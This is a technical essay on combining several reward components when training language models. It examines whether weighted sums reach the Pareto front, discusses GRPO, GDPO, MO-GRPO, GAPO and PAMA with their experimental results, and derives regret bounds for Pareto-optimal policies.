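- counting how many components reach a set threshold;
- maximising one component subject to a minimum on another.

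The second of these can be checked by hand. Suppose the agent again chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Tossing a fair coin gives an expected return of 0.5 on both rewards, while either action alone gives 0 on one of them, so the coin toss is best. But no single reward can make the coin toss better than both actions, because its expected value is the average of theirs. The four-action example is one of the degenerate cases, because no action there scores higher on brevity than on correctness. The lowest expected return is therefore always the one for brevity, and a reward for brevity alone expresses the objective.

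To explain their result, Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent maximising its lowest return may need to remember how much of each reward it has already collected. This is right if each episode is valued separately, but it doesn't apply to their own definition, which uses expected returns. As Rodriguez-Soto notes, a stationary policy can match the expected returns of any other policy. For expected returns, the obstacle to using one fixed reward is that the objective is non-linear, as in the coin toss.

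### Components with different discount rates

A weighted sum of returns can't always be turned into a fixed reward. The expected return of a weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of the expected returns only if all the components have the same discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent that must choose between work and play at every step. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and the agent adds the two discounted returns.

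| Plan | Play return | Work return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always work | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same problem, so it plays again and puts off work another day. If it replans at every step, it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

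Discounted to the start, a unit of work reward at step $t$ counts for $0.9^t$ and a unit of play reward for $0.5^t$. The weight of work relative to play therefore grows as $(0.9/0.5)^t = 1.8^t$, which a reward with constant weights cannot reproduce. After one step it is 1.8, enough to make working better than playing, and after ten steps it is about 357.

A policy that ignores time also does badly on the separate components. If the agent plays with probability 0.5 at every step, its returns are 0.5 for play and 1.5 for work. Playing once and then working gives the same play return and a work return of 2.7, so it dominates the time-independent policy.

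Pitis turns the example into an impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes that the objectives and their combination all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, that the combination ranks two prospects equally whenever every objective does, and that every objective affects the combination. It also assumes that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices agree with tomorrow's preferences. No combination satisfies all of these assumptions if the objectives can have any discount rates and past events cannot affect the combined preferences.

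The proof uses two prospects for tomorrow that are equally good under the first objective but not under the second. Only the second objective affects how the combination ranks them, so the combination must discount at the second objective's rate. Swapping the objectives shows that it must also discount at the first objective's rate, which is possible only if the two rates are equal.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. The agent must store one extra number per objective, and once the state includes these numbers, the combined reward is Markovian again. In the example, if the combined discount factor is 0.9, the weight on work stays constant while the weight on play shrinks by a factor of 5/9 at each step.

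Pitis is not fully satisfied with this remedy because it lets the first step's preferences govern every later step. If the agent instead resets the weights every $N$ steps, it plays once in every $N$ steps. Pitis also proposes letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually. The right choice depends on whose preferences should count, which the theorem can't determine.

This problem can arise for agents that act over many steps, where using one discount factor for the whole composite reward means assuming that the designers are equally patient about every component. It doesn't arise when rewards are given only once, at the end of a single answer.

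### Parties with different beliefs

Weights may also have to change when a system serves several people who disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers two parties who choose a policy for a shared agent before it acts. The parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The components are the two parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs.

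By Critch and Russell's theorem, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that each action it takes maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid h] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $E_j[U_j \mid h]$ is party $j$'s expected utility given $h$ and $j$'s own beliefs. $P_j(o)$ is the probability that party $j$ assigned in advance to the observations $o$ in that history, given the actions taken. A party whose predictions come true therefore gains weight. Critch and Russell allow a starting weight of zero, which leads to the same error as in VORTEX.

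In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this to splitting.

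With equal starting weights, the bet is optimal under the theorem. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's utility by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving the whole cake to Alice then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

Now suppose the robot looks at the cake and applies fixed weights, $r$ for Alice and $1-r$ for Bob. If $r$ is below 1/3 it gives Bob the whole cake, if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and if $r$ is above 2/3 it gives Alice the whole cake. The colour can affect the choice only by breaking ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3. Critch and Russell also check these cases and find that, for every $r$, at least one of the two expects no more than 20.

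This is consistent with the weighted-sum theorem, because the bet maximises an equally weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs before the cake appears. But the weights on their utilities have to change after the robot observes something. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their predictions would always be equally accurate and the weights would stay fixed.

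It's less clear that such a policy serves the parties well. If red and green are equally likely, each party gets an average of 15 from the bet, but would have got 20 from splitting the cake. Whatever the true probability, at least one party does worse on average than with an even split. Pitis makes a similar objection to a later paper by Desai, Critch and Russell, and concludes that it would be better to bring the parties' probability estimates together when the agent is better informed than they are.

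Different models of the environment create the same need for memory. Grand-Clément gives an example with two candidate models and two actions, which I'll call left and right.

In the first model, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right has no effect. In the second, going right earns a reward of 4 and going left has no effect. Each step of delay halves the value of later rewards.

An agent that goes left and then right gets 1 in the first model and 2 in the second, because it learns which model is correct when an action has no effect. A stationary policy must always go left to get 1 in the first model, and so gets 0 in the second. Stationary policies still fall short when they randomise. Going left half the time at every step gets 0.67 and 2.67, whereas going left first with probability 1/3 and switching after a failure gets 0.67 and 3.33. Grand-Clément proves that stationary policies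 are enough to reach the whole Pareto front if the models share their transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. Component rewards scored on the same episodes satisfy this condition, so neither complication arises for a composite like RSafe's.

### What a richer state can restore

Designers can often recover a single reward by adding information to the state. If they want to value each episode separately, they can compute $u(G)$ when the episode ends and give it as the only reward. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so a reward for the whole answer can be a product, a gate or any other function of the component scores.

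Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about such transformations. They prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This rules out the standard formulas for risk aversion. They allow an exception for tree-shaped problems, where only one path leads to each state, but consider it of little use because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. This objection is weaker for language models, because text generation is tree-shaped and the reward function can score the finished answer.

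Critch and Russell's problem also becomes an ordinary single-reward problem if a hidden coin, with probabilities $w_1$ and $w_2$, decides at the start whose beliefs and utility function are the true ones. The shifting weights are then, up to a common factor, the agent's changing estimate of how the coin landed. However, the resulting problem can be very hard to solve. Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for two models with equal weights, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

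Adding more state cannot reduce a non-linear utility of the averages to one fixed reward, because the coin-toss argument applies to any reward computed from episodes, including one that uses the full history.

A policy can still be trained on such a utility if the weights change during training. Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of $u(V_1, \dots, V_m)$ when $u$ is differentiable. By the chain rule, each update is then a step on a weighted sum in which component $i$ has the weight $\partial u/\partial V_i$ at the current policy. If $u$ is the product $V_1V_2$, the weight on $V_1$ is the current value of $V_2$, and vice versa. Suppose two actions give rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). Fixed equal weights would give every policy the same score, but these changing weights favour whichever component is lower until the policy chooses each action half the time.

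## Does training on a composite reward reach the Pareto front?

The theorem behind premise 3 applies to a policy that maximises the composite exactly. A real training run stops after a limited number of updates, learns from a few sampled answers per prompt, and often optimises something slightly different from the composite its developers wrote down. Any of these can produce a dominated policy.

### The cost of stopping short

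A policy whose weighted sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum may still be able to improve by up to $\varepsilon / w_i$ on component $i$ with the others unchanged, because a gain of $d$ on that component adds only $w_i d$ to the sum. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $w_i$ is 0.05, the possible improvement is up to 0.2, which is a fifth of the scale for a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the trained policy's weighted sum of rewards is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If another policy is better on several components and worse on none, the weighted sum of its improvements can't exceed $\varepsilon$. When the weights add up to 1, no policy can therefore be better by more than $\varepsilon$ on every component at once. But another policy could still be much better on a component with a small weight. Developers also rarely know $\varepsilon$, because they don't know the maximum.

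### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Many training methods subtract a penalty when the policy departs from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write them. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the best policy for a score $s$ with such a penalty. It gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to

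$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

Every answer that the reference model might write therefore keeps some probability, even if another answer dominates it. Suppose that in the four-action example the reference model plays a3 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy still plays a3 with probability 0.48, although a4 dominates it. The policy's expected correctness is 0.66 and its expected brevity is 0.23. A mixture of a1 and a2 could have the same expected correctness and an expected brevity of 0.34.

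The penalised optimum is Pareto-optimal if closeness to the reference model counts as another component, with weight $\beta$. It only approximately maximises the composite of the original rewards. The shortfall is at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the best unpenalised policy from the reference model, since otherwise that policy would have a higher penalised score. In most of Lu and Jiang's experiments, $\beta$ is 0.001. If the reference model would write the best answer to a prompt once in a million attempts, the shortfall on that prompt is at most 0.014. Even so small a shortfall in the composite can mean a large loss in a component with a small weight.

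### How GRPO combines rewards

GRPO, as described earlier, scores each answer against the others in its group. If the group has $G$ answers and the weighted rewards of answer $j$ add up to $R_j$, the advantage of that answer is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

An update raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer accordingly. Clipping limits the change by ending a token's effect on the update once its probability has moved in the intended direction by a set proportion, often 20%.

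Dividing the totals of all answers to a prompt by the same number keeps the components' relative weights the same within that prompt. It also makes small differences in reward on one prompt count as much as large differences on another.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to this loss of scale. Their example has two answers, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.7071, and the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. An answer that earns both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that earns a single reward.

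Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. For total rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages stay at ±0.7071, but for totals of 0 and 2 they become ±1.4142. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO normalises each reward separately, which discards a different kind of information. If three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO yields non-zero advantages in this case where GRPO yields none, but this is true of each reward's own advantages and not of their equally weighted sum.

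Such cancellation can stall training. In the earlier example, two prompts are equally common. The possible answers to one score (1, 0) or (0, 0.1), and those to the other score (0.1, 0) or (0, 1). GRPO with equal weights reinforces the answers that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and moves towards average returns of (0.5, 0.5). Separate normalisation removes meaningful differences of scale along with arbitrary ones. Here it makes a gain of 1 on one reward count as much as a loss of 0.1 on the other, so every advantage is zero. A policy that starts by choosing evenly between the answers therefore stays at (0.275, 0.275), which is dominated by (0.5, 0.5).

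### What GDPO achieved

GDPO mostly did better than GRPO in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. One task was calling software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, five times each. On a standard test of tool use, the smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model (3 billion parameters) also did better on both measures with GDPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the smaller model scored 0% on format.

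Part of GDPO's advantage here may come from a change in how the rewards are weighted. The correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's, so normalising the two separately gives format more weight. GRPO with a larger format weight might have closed some of the gap.

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues used two rewards, each 0 or 1, for giving a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps and tested them on five benchmarks, including AIME competition problems. They also tried a gated version, in which only correct answers could earn the length reward.

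| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | none | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| | GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| | GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

For the 1.5B model, GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and length on all five benchmarks. The GRPO policy was therefore not Pareto-optimal on these tests, because the same network could represent a policy that dominated it. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO broke the length limit less often in all fifteen comparisons, but its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is thus slightly too strong.

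A programming task rewarded passing tests, running without errors, and being brief once all tests passed. Both methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

The training curves also show the model improving on an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. With either method, the 1.5B model reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered more with GDPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

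Liu and colleagues then tried to protect correctness by lowering the length weight for the 7B model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute the weak effect to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. Some insensitivity to the weight would be expected even with perfect training, because the same corner of the front can be optimal for a range of weights.

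Gating worked better than reweighting. With GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, bringing it above the untrained model's, though it also led to more overlong answers. Changing the length weight had a steadier effect with gating. But gating replaces the length reward with a reward for answers that are both short and correct, so the original theorem no longer applies to correctness and length scored separately. On the Minerva benchmark, the ungated GDPO model did slightly better than the gated one on both measures, with 53.8% accuracy against 53.4% and 0.1% overlong answers against 1.0%.

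### Reward variance acts as a weight

The weights in a composite don't by themselves determine how much each reward influences training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage when the group is very large and the rewards have equal nominal weights. For uncorrelated rewards it is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

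where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second almost completely determines which answers training favours. When rewards are correlated, the formula has an extra term for their covariances.

The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, but omits GDPO's normalisation across the batch. If $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

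A reward's variance may be large only because the reward is noisy. In one test, Ichihara and colleagues gave a policy 50 actions and three rewards with very different amounts of noise. In expectation, all three rewards ranked the actions in the same order, so one action was best on every reward and optimal under any positive weights. GRPO still learned more slowly than MO-GRPO because the noisiest reward dominated the signal. Training can therefore fall short of the Pareto front even when the rewards don't conflict.

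They also trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60 and raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, in part because the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, to 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A separate judge model preferred MO-GRPO's output to the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons, but preferred GRPO's in only 35.6%.

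But GRPO's two scores add up to 1.50 and MO-GRPO's to 1.35, and GRPO also had the higher sum for the other two models, so GRPO did better on the composite it was trained on. MO-GRPO gave better translations because it in effect maximised a different composite. A penalty for output in the wrong language removed most of the difference in the English-to-Chinese task. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time.

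Ichihara and colleagues also tried rescaling each reward by a mean and standard deviation estimated once, before training. This avoided the failure nearly as well as MO-GRPO did, and it fits the argument from Pareto-optimality better because the resulting weights are fixed and known. With MO-GRPO and GDPO, the rate at which one reward trades against another differs from prompt to prompt and shifts as the answers change. A Pareto-optimal policy has to use the same rate on every prompt, and the two-prompt example shows what can happen when the rate varies.

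### When one reward falls as the composite rises

Lu and Jiang use the term cross-objective interference for training that improves some rewards while others get worse. They show that, for a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the expected value of reward $m$ is approximately

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the composite score, the covariance is over the policy's own answers to a prompt $x$, and the average is over prompts. A reward improves if answers with a high composite also tend to score well on that reward. For a weighted sum, the covariance is $\sum_j w_j \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$, so a heavily weighted easy reward can make it negative for a hard one.

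Interference doesn't necessarily move a policy away from the Pareto front. If the only possible answers are correct but long or wrong but short, and the weights favour conciseness, then the policy has to lose accuracy to maximise the composite reward. The problem is more serious when a better answer exists but the policy rarely produces it. Suppose a model gives three answers, scored on accuracy, conciseness and clarity with equal weights.

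| Answer | Scores | Composite | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long, unclear | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, short, clear | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 0.49 |
| Correct, short, clear | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.01 |

The covariance between accuracy and the composite is −0.08 at the start. With exact updates of the kind Lu and Jiang analyse, accuracy falls from 0.51 to 0.22 while the composite rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The good answer then becomes common enough for accuracy to recover, eventually to 1. A developer watching only the composite would see steady progress, but a run that ended at the low point would leave a badly dominated policy. With sampled groups, recovery may take longer, because at first a group of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing the good answer.

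Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights and six established alternatives on mathematics problems with these three rewards, using three Qwen models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Every method showed interference between the rewards on at least some models. With fixed weights, one of the two Qwen2.5 models quickly lost accuracy as it gained conciseness and clarity, whereas Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three. The gradients of the rewards seldom pointed in opposing directions, so the usual test for conflicting objectives would have found no problem. Chebyshev scalarisation, one of the alternatives, was at a disadvantage because Lu and Jiang applied it to the rewards of single tokens, but its guarantees apply to expected returns.

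They also propose Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), which raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In their curves, CTWA gave the most balanced results, though a method with explicit constraints sometimes kept slightly higher accuracy.

A further theorem in the paper gives conditions under which training would reach the global maximum of the composite, but as printed, these conditions can't be met. The theorem needs a certain constant to be positive, which for an answer of $L$ tokens requires the best answer's odds under the policy to be at least about $2/(\varepsilon\sqrt{L})$. Here $\varepsilon$ now stands for the margin in another requirement, that every token's probability be at most $1-\varepsilon$. That cap keeps the best answer's odds at or below $1/(\varepsilon L)$, which is always smaller than the odds needed. The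 covariance law doesn't depend on this theorem.

### Pareto-stationarity

Some methods use the gradients of all the rewards to look for a direction that improves every reward. Their guarantees concern Pareto-stationarity, a local property. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as Pareto-stationary if no direction of change in its parameters has a positive slope for every reward. Equivalently, some weighted average of the rewards' gradients, with non-negative weights, is zero.

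Every Pareto-optimal policy in their setting is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse is false, partly because Pareto-stationarity considers only small changes to the policy. Suppose again that a policy writes two letters, each A with probability $p$. Two rewards both give 1 for AA, but for BB one gives 0.5 and the other 0.6. If $p$ starts below 1/3, small improvements on either reward move it towards 0. At $p = 0$ the policy always writes BB, and no small change improves either reward, even though always writing AA would be better on both.

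The other reason is that a policy is Pareto-stationary whenever the gradient of any one reward is zero. Suppose every answer a model writes is short, so that the length reward is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on length makes the weighted average of the gradients zero, so the policy is Pareto-stationary even if a small step could raise accuracy without lowering the length reward. The GDPO experiments were close to this situation after the first 100 steps.

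Some papers on these methods don't clearly distinguish Pareto-stationarity from Pareto-optimality. Li and colleagues say in their abstract that their method converges towards a Pareto-optimal solution, but their theorems show only that each small step improves every reward until the policy is Pareto-stationary. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes a Pareto-stationary point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse, which is the definition of Pareto-optimality.

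### Combining gradients: GAPO and PAMA

Both methods build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). If $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are the gradients of the expected rewards, MGDA looks for the shortest vector among their weighted averages:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Bigl\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Bigr\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

If the shortest vector is zero, the policy is Pareto-stationary. Otherwise, a small enough step along it improves every reward.

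For example, let $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.9, the direction is (0.3, 0.9), and both rewards improve at the same rate of 0.9. Li and colleagues consider this a drawback, because a reward that is near its maximum slows the improvement of one that is still far from its own. Their method, Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$. With $p = 1$, the direction in the example becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the rewards improve at rates of 1.5 and 0.5. With $p = 2$, the rates are 0.9 and 0.1. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the weights from the gradients of the network's last layer only, so the guarantee that all rewards improve together doesn't cover the other layers.

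A variant called P-GAPO lets users state preferences. It scales all gradients to the same length and adds them using the user's weights. The weighted sum no longer guarantees that every reward improves. With two rewards and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gradients can never cancel, because the smaller can offset at most a quarter of the larger. The method therefore keeps moving towards the preferred reward even at a good compromise, so the final trade-off depends on when training stops.

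PAMA, a method by He and Maghsudi, avoids computing a separate gradient for each reward, which takes a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. It replaces the length of the combined gradient with an upper bound that depends only on the advantages, and sets negative advantages to zero. The combined advantage is then the smallest of the component advantages. An answer with advantages of 0.7 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity gets 0.2, and an answer that is below average on either gets 0.

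He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over sampled answers. They say this makes no difference, but it does if PAMA chooses its weights separately for each answer, as their formula suggests. In the two-prompt example, if the policy chooses each answer equally often, every answer is above average on one reward and below average on the other. The combined advantages are then all zero, so training stops. Yet a small shift towards (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on the other would raise both average returns, so the policy isn't Pareto-stationary.

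PAMA did well in He and Maghsudi's own tests. When they trained GPT-2 to write film reviews that were both positive and long, PAMA reached higher values on both rewards than fixed weights or an approximate form of MGDA. It also did well on humour and length with a larger GPT-2, and on harmlessness and length with a 7-billion-parameter model. But each test included a reward for length, which is easy to raise along with the other reward. Lu and Jiang tested PAMA on rewards that were harder to raise together. It kept accuracy high on two models but barely improved conciseness or clarity, as one might expect from a rule that rewards only answers above average on everything.

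### Fixed or changing weights?

MGDA and GAPO recompute their weights at every step, and other methods adjust the weights on the rewards directly. Safe RLHF, for instance, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm and raises the weight on harmlessness while the model exceeds the limit. Fast RL starts with equal weights and updates them during training. Ichihara and Jinnai's *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* adjusts GRPO's weights according to the progress on each objective and applies the method to advertising text.

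*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* compares several of these on Mistral-7B, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The same reward models produced the scores below, on test prompts from the dataset used for training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
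| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO with $p = 1$ dominates Safe RLHF, Fast RL and MGDA, so changing the reward weights does not guarantee reaching the front. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF gained so little harmlessness because the original model already nearly met the limit, which made the weight on harmlessness shrink quickly. On a second set of prompts, the model trained for helpfulness alone scored 9.44 on helpfulness while GAPO scored 12.56, so even training on a single reward had not found the best available policy for those prompts.

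The comparison with fixed weights was closer. Li and colleagues ran P-GAPO and fixed weights at four settings each. P-GAPO mostly did better with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and fixed weights did slightly better with 0.2 and 0.8. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, the dynamic weighting that Lu, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 lost accuracy as quickly as fixed weights on one of the Qwen2.5 models.

When the weights change during training, the policy is not maximising any single stated composite, and the composite's value becomes hard to interpret. If a policy scores 0.9 on one reward and 0.3 on another, moving the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the composite from 0.6 to 0.78 even though the policy has not changed. The weighted-sum theorem still applies if the weights settle at positive values and the policy maximises the resulting sum, but the developers learn only afterwards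 which trade-off they have chosen. They can state it in advance if they derive the changing weights from a fixed utility function, such as the product $V_1V_2$, for which the current returns determine the weights. Weights that depend on reward variances, covariances or recent progress generally do not come from such a function.

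## How much does Pareto-optimality rule out?

Even if training produces a Pareto-optimal policy, that policy may be bad, because the Pareto front can include policies that no designer would choose.

### Policies that qualify easily

If only one policy maximises the expected return on a component reward, that policy is Pareto-optimal, however low its returns on the other components. To dominate it, another policy would have to achieve at least the same expected return on that component, and no other policy does.

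A policy that never answers a question can be Pareto-optimal for correctness and brevity. Suppose that an answer's brevity score is 1 if the answer is empty and falls with every token. A policy that always gives an empty answer is then Pareto-optimal, because no other policy has an expected brevity of 1. Requiring both rewards to have positive weights does not exclude it. If the only alternative is always correct and scores 0.6 on brevity, the empty policy has the higher weighted sum whenever brevity has more than about 71% of the weight.

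A brevity reward that stays at its maximum up to a set length avoids this. The length penalty that Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues use is zero for every turn of up to 400 tokens, so a short, correct turn ties with an empty one on length and can dominate it.

In the extreme case where the only two components are a reward and its negative, every policy is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that does better on one does worse on the other. With equal weights, every policy also maximises the weighted sum, which is always zero. Designers would come close to this if they rewarded detail with the word count and brevity with its negative. If they added a third component, one policy could dominate another, but only if both had exactly the same expected word count.

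### A dominated policy can be the better one

Suppose the true reward in the four-action example is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity. Then a1 scores 0.90, a4 scores 0.615, a3 scores 0.56 and a2 scores 0.50, so the dominated action a3 is better than the Pareto-optimal action a2. Dominance guarantees that a4 beats a3, but it doesn't rank a2 against a3, because each is better than the other on one component.

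The translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues include a similar case. On accuracy and readability in Japanese, the MO-GRPO version of Llama-3.2-3B dominates the original model. No version they compared dominates the GRPO version or one trained with a variant called Dr. GRPO. Yet the judge model rated the original model's translations better than GRPO's in most comparisons, and rated Dr. GRPO's better than the original's only 42.6% of the time. The same pattern appeared when they trained Llama to translate into Chinese. The two scores also failed to penalise output in the wrong language reliably, so badly chosen weights are not the whole explanation.

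### How much true reward can a Pareto-optimal policy lose?

Regret measures the loss. Suppose that the true reward is itself a weighted sum of the listed components, with non-negative weights $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_m$ that add up to 1. This is a generous assumption, since it means that the designers have left nothing out. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\operatorname{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \sum_i w^*_i V_i(\pi') \;-\; \sum_i w^*_i V_i(\pi).$$

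With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a2 has a regret of 0.40 and the dominated a3 has a regret of 0.34.

If every component runs from 0 to 1, no policy can have a regret above 1. Pareto-optimality lowers this limit only a little, to 1 minus the smallest true weight. Unless a Pareto-optimal policy ties with the best policy under the true weights on every component, the best policy must be worse on at least one component $i$, since otherwise it would dominate. Its whole advantage then comes from the other components, whose weights add up to $1 - w^*_i$, so the regret is at most $1 - w^*_i$.

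With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit on regret is 0.9, and a Pareto-optimal policy can come very close to it. Suppose there are two policies, with returns of (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The second is Pareto-optimal, and it maximises the weighted sum if the weights are 0.005 and 0.995. Its regret under the true weights is 0.899. With ten equally weighted components, the limit is also 0.9.

Knowing that a policy is optimal for *some* weights therefore gives almost no protection. A useful bound has to depend on the distance between the training weights $w$ and the true weights $w^*$. Let both sets of weights add up to 1, let $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ maximise the sums weighted by $w$ and $w^*$ respectively, and let $\Delta_i = V_i(\pi^*) - V_i(\pi)$.

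1. The regret of $\pi$ is $\sum_i w^*_i \Delta_i$, which equals $\sum_i (w^*_i - w_i)\Delta_i + \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$.
2. The last sum is never positive, because no policy has a higher sum than $\pi$ under the weights $w$.
3. Each $\Delta_i$ lies between −1 and 1. The regret is therefore at most $\sum_i |w^*_i - w_i|$.

If training stops $\varepsilon$ short of the maximum, the sum in step 2 can be as large as $\varepsilon$, and the bound rises by the same amount.

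For example, training weights of 0.49 on correctness and 0.51 on brevity select a2. Each weight is 0.41 away from its true value, so the bound is 0.82, about twice the actual regret of 0.40. The bound is loose because the example's scores for each component span only half of the range from 0 to 1, and accounting for this reduces it to 0.41. If each weight were off by 0.05, the regret could not exceed 0.1.

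The derivation uses the fact that $\pi$ maximises a particular weighted sum, and it does not use dominance. The guarantee holds because the weights in that sum are nearly right.

### How many alternatives does dominance eliminate?

Dominance eliminates fewer alternatives as the list of components grows. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, study $n$ alternatives with $k$ scores each, where all the scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $p_{k,n}$ be the probability that a given alternative is undominated. If the distribution is continuous, so that ties have probability zero, then

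$$p_{1,n} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad p_{k,n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} p_{k-1,u} \quad \text{for } k > 1.$$

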